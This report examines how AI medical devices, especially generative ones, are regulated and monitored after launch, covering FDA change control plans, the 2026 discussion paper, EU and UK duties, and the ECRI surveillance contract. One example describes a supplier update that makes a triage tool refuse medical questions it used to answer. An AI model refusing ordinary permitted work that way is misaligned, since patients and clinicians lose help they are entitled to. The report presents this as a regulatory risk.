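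Companies also design products to stay outside the FDA's oversight. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by doing administrative work. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature that gives users wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. General-purpose chatbots are outside the FDA's oversight too, although many people ask them about their health. If an AI scribe isn't a device, its maker has no duties under device law, and the hospital may be the only organization other than the maker that tests it.

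A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative device. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, as proof that a narrow language-model function can be cleared. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface that follows a fixed protocol, so the two accounts may differ only over what makes a device generative.

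### Updates by the foundation model's supplier

Even the maker of a regulated device may not control the model it is built on. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a foundation model can influence which requests a product refuses and how it formats its output. Suppose a supplier makes its model more cautious about medical questions, and a triage tool built on the model starts refusing questions it used to answer. The supplier never tested the triage tool, and the hospital sees the same product name. The tool's maker is responsible for the device but may have had no notice of the update.

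The FDA is discussing the idea of a Foundation Model Device Master File. A supplier could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model, such as known failures in health care and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions, with the supplier's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", so a voluntary file may not help much with the suppliers that matter most.

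Innolitics advises device makers to take the more direct route of negotiating a contract that provides for fixed model versions and advance notice of changes. It has also suggested rerunning a standard test every night. Like the fixed set of expert-labelled cases described earlier, a nightly test could reveal an unannounced update within a day if the update affects something the test measures.

### What binds and what doesn't

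US documents on AI devices differ greatly in legal force.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding law since December 2022 | Updates under a plan that the FDA has authorised |
| Quality system rules | Binding regulation | How makers design devices, control changes and keep records |
| Guidance on change control plans, August 2025 | Recommendations | What a plan should contain |
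| Request for comment, September 2025 | Questions only | How people monitor AI devices in use |
| Discussion paper, August 2026 | Questions only | How the FDA might regulate generative devices |

In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a maker can take another approach that satisfies the law. The last two documents contain no recommendations.

### Predetermined change control plans

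A maker normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker and the agency settle certain changes in advance. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which recommends that a plan have three parts:

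- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

Suppose the maker of a retinal reader expects clinics to buy new cameras. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on photographs from those cameras. The maker can release the new version without another submission if it reaches 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity on photographs from clinics that supplied no training data. (The numbers are invented.) If sensitivity is only 85%, the plan doesn't permit the release. If the maker also wants the software to detect glaucoma, which the plan doesn't mention, it will probably need a new submission.

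The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), says that if a maker departs from its plan, the device would generally become legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. It covers both automatic software updates and those that people carry out. It also recommends telling users that the device has a plan, that updates may alter its performance, and how the current version performs. Hospitals need this information to know when to revalidate the device.

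Section 515C also limits how far unreviewed changes can accumulate across products. When a maker using the 510(k) pathway claims equivalence to an older device that has a change control plan, it must compare its own device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one later changed under the plan.

But these plans do little about drift. They govern changes the maker makes, and many declines begin with changes at the hospital. The maker also doesn't have to carry out a planned update. A locked device could lose ten percentage points of sensitivity at one hospital without violating its plan. The law allows the FDA to require notification when a device doesn't function as intended under a plan, but somebody has to detect the problem first.

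### The September 2025 request for comment

The FDA asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It observed that makers evaluate many devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in a changing environment. It was particularly interested in methods that hospitals already use at scale and that real-world evidence supports.

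The request contained 15 questions in six groups, and answers were due by 1 December 2025. One question was about how respondents balance human expert review with automated monitoring, and the practical advantages and disadvantages of each. Others were about what triggers a closer evaluation, how people define and respond to a decline, and how clinicians' behaviour affects performance over time.

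These questions suggest that the FDA has not settled on a standard. Research on monitoring shows that automated checks can't fully replace expert labels, but the FDA has not specified how many cases experts should review.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper on generative devices contains 26 questions and describes in more detail what monitoring might involve. The agency would first rate a product's risk on two scales, one for how independently the product acts, from giving information to acting alone, and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A cardiovascular risk score would rank low on the first scale, and software that tells a patient to go to an emergency department would rank higher. A chatbot can move up this scale during a conversation if it begins with general information and ends by telling the patient what to do.

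Before launch, the maker would test the product on benchmarks covering skills such as recognising emergencies, staying within its intended use and calculating doses. The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean a test on past cases, a silent trial, a test with actors playing patients, a review by clinicians or a prospective study.

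After launch, Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible forms of monitoring:

- The maker periodically repeats the benchmarks and compares the results with the original thresholds.
- Clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- The maker or another party monitors for drift or declining performance.

The first two complement each other, as a fixed test set and fresh samples do in a hospital's own monitoring. The FDA also asks how to divide these tasks among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others, so the paper does not settle who is responsible.

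The agency asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. It also suggests that expert graders should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model. Innolitics takes this to mean that an AI judge is admissible, but the suggestion appears in a discussion paper, which can't authorize the use of one.

Covington notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much testing or monitoring each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to the three existing classes of medical device. The deadline for comments was 19 October 2026, and formal policy could be months or years away. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and authorised its first change control plans in 2020, well before it issued final guidance on them. It may likewise set expectations for generative devices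 through individual decisions before it has a general policy.

### Less evidence before launch, more afterwards

According to the paper, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks at launch if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical software to market, argues for this. A study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product. The maker has to pay for the study before it has any revenue, which can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the patients and versions in actual use, and it can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics concludes that the exchange would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its point about the limits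 of testing one version on one group is sound. The history of Epic's sepsis model shows how poorly results from one version and setting can predict results in another.

Innolitics also assumes that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. Owens's experience suggests otherwise, and so does the experience of the radiologist whose vendor had no suggestions for monitoring.

Innolitics has proposed monitoring that relies heavily on AI. One model would create test cases for each site, another would supply the correct answers, and software would compare those answers with the device's output every night. People would audit the AI grader against an acceptance rate above 95%. As with any AI judge, that rate would not show how many unsafe outputs the grader catches.

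The FDA may also lack the legal power to make the exchange, and it expressly leaves open whether its ideas fit within existing law. Lenz (2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*) thinks the proposals for testing before launch fit existing processes, but that those for control after launch may need new authority. She points out that current quality rules require verification when a maker changes a device's design, whereas a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence at launch and then couldn't enforce the monitoring, patients would face the added risk without the monitoring meant to offset it.

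Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after launch to fill some gaps in the evidence for devices in two of its review pathways, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. The FDA is now testing a related approach in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts participating digital health companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect real-world data. According to MedTech Dive, one participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

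The strongest objection is that the exchange protects patients only if the monitoring works. In an invented example, a tool replies to 10,000 patient messages a week. Its maker expects 1% of the replies to be dangerous, but 3% are. Clinicians read 100 random replies a week, and the maker pauses the tool if they find nine or more dangerous ones in four weeks. This rule has about an 85% chance of catching the problem in the first four weeks, by which time patients have received about 800 more dangerous replies than the maker expected. If nobody reads the replies, the excess reaches about 10,400 in a year.

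In a silent trial, clinicians could read the same 400 replies before launch, when no patient would receive them. They would be just as likely to find the problem and would spend no more time. The exchange is therefore hard to justify for errors that a small silent trial would reveal. It makes more sense for very rare failures, for how patients and clinicians respond to the output, and for changes that happen later.

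The exchange also changes the maker's incentives, because the maker no longer has to produce the evidence before it can sell the product. It earns money while the evidence is incomplete, and bad results threaten its sales. To work, the exchange would need deadlines, reviewers who don't depend on the maker, and a rule that restricts or suspends the product if the maker doesn't produce the evidence.

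### Duties in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to actively collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires makers of high-risk AI to have a monitoring plan. High-risk AI includes AI devices that need certification by an outside body. Makers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits and remain aware of automation bias.

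The AI Act gives hospitals that use high-risk systems duties of their own, though these do not yet apply to medical devices. A hospital must assign oversight of each system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system according to the maker's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the maker and the authorities and suspend use. The Act doesn't say how many cases an expert should check.

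In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require device manufacturers to run a post-market surveillance system and report serious incidents. Britain has no counterpart to the oversight duties that the AI Act places on hospitals.

### Accreditation and registries

In the United States, professional and accrediting bodies offer hospitals help with monitoring, but following their advice is mostly voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after deployment and report safety problems, whether or not the tools count as medical devices. Following it was not required for accreditation when it was published.

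The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects imaging AI results and information from radiologists' reports at participating sites. A site can follow its own figures over time and compare them with other sites' figures. This could help a small hospital, which may have too few cases to interpret its results alone. But the AI's answer may have influenced the radiologists' reports, which is a common weakness of comparing the two.

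### The ECRI contract

On 3 December 2026, ECRI, a US nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices in clinical use. ECRI (2026) says it will recruit hospitals across the country, analyse 12 months of performance data from their AI devices, and publish the analysis in a web-based tool with dashboards. Hospitals will also get a public tool for documenting how their devices perform, and ECRI will test selected devices in its laboratory and publish the evaluations.

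Pooling data from many hospitals would provide more cases of rare conditions than a single hospital sees, and it could show whether a device's performance has declined everywhere or at only one site. A decline at every hospital in the same week would suggest a software update, while a decline at only one would suggest a local cause.

The project has no results yet. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so if ECRI collects the 12 months of data after that, the full analysis can't appear before the spring of 2028. In its announcement, ECRI doesn't name the devices or say who will supply the reference standard. The source of the reference standard matters most, because a dashboard of alerts and overrides would reveal much less than one based on confirmed diagnoses. Hospitals that volunteer may also monitor their tools better than most. The contract covers medical devices, so it leaves out AI scribes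 and other tools that fall outside device law.
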